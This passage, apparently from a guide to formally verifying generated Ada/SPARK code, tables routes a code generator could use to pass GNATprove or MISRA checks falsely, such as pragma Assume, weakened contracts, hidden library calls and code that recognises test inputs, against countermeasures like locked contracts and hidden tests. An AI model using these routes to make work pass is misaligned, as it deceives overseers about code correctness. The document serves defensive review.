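Teams also need independent evidence that the checker works. MISRA requires proof that each tool can detect the violations it is supposed to find, and suggests running it on a set of files that each break one guideline. A team using GNATprove could keep a few faulty subprograms, such as the original `Select_Gain`, and confirm after every update that the tool still rejects them.

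### Which countermeasure works against which route

In the table, "closes" means the generator can no longer use the route to pass. "Reveals" means the route remains open but a careful person can find it, and "misses" means the countermeasure gives no sign of it. The columns for locks and bans apply to cases where the generator cannot change the locks or bans. A test reveals a problem only if it includes a case where the program goes wrong, such as the byte 200.

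| Route | Approved reason and review | Lists | Bans | Locked contracts and settings | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded body | Reveals | Reveals, with `--assumptions` | Closes | Misses | Reveals |
| `pragma Assume` | Reveals | Reveals, by text search | Closes | Misses | Reveals |
| Justified message | Reveals | Reveals, in the summary table | Closes | Misses | Reveals |
| MISRA deviation | Reveals | Reveals, in the deviation records | Closes, if the guideline is mandatory | Misses | Reveals |
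| Unchecked conversion that can give an invalid value | Reveals | Reveals, by text search | Closes | Misses | Reveals |
| Rewrite such as `Raw mod 16` | Misses | Misses | Misses | Closes, if the contract is complete | Reveals |
| Contract weakened later | Misses | Misses | Misses | Closes | Reveals |
| Contract weak or wrong from the start | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reveals |
| New precondition that excluded callers ignore | Reveals, if reviewers read the callers | Misses | Misses | Closes | Reveals |
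| Forbidden call moved to an unanalysed library | Reveals, if the project declares the library | Reveals, in the library's symbols | Misses | Closes, if the set of analysed files is fixed | Reveals |
| Code that recognises the test inputs | Misses | Misses | Misses | Closes, if the contract is complete | Reveals, if the tests are hidden |
| Defect in the checker | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reveals |
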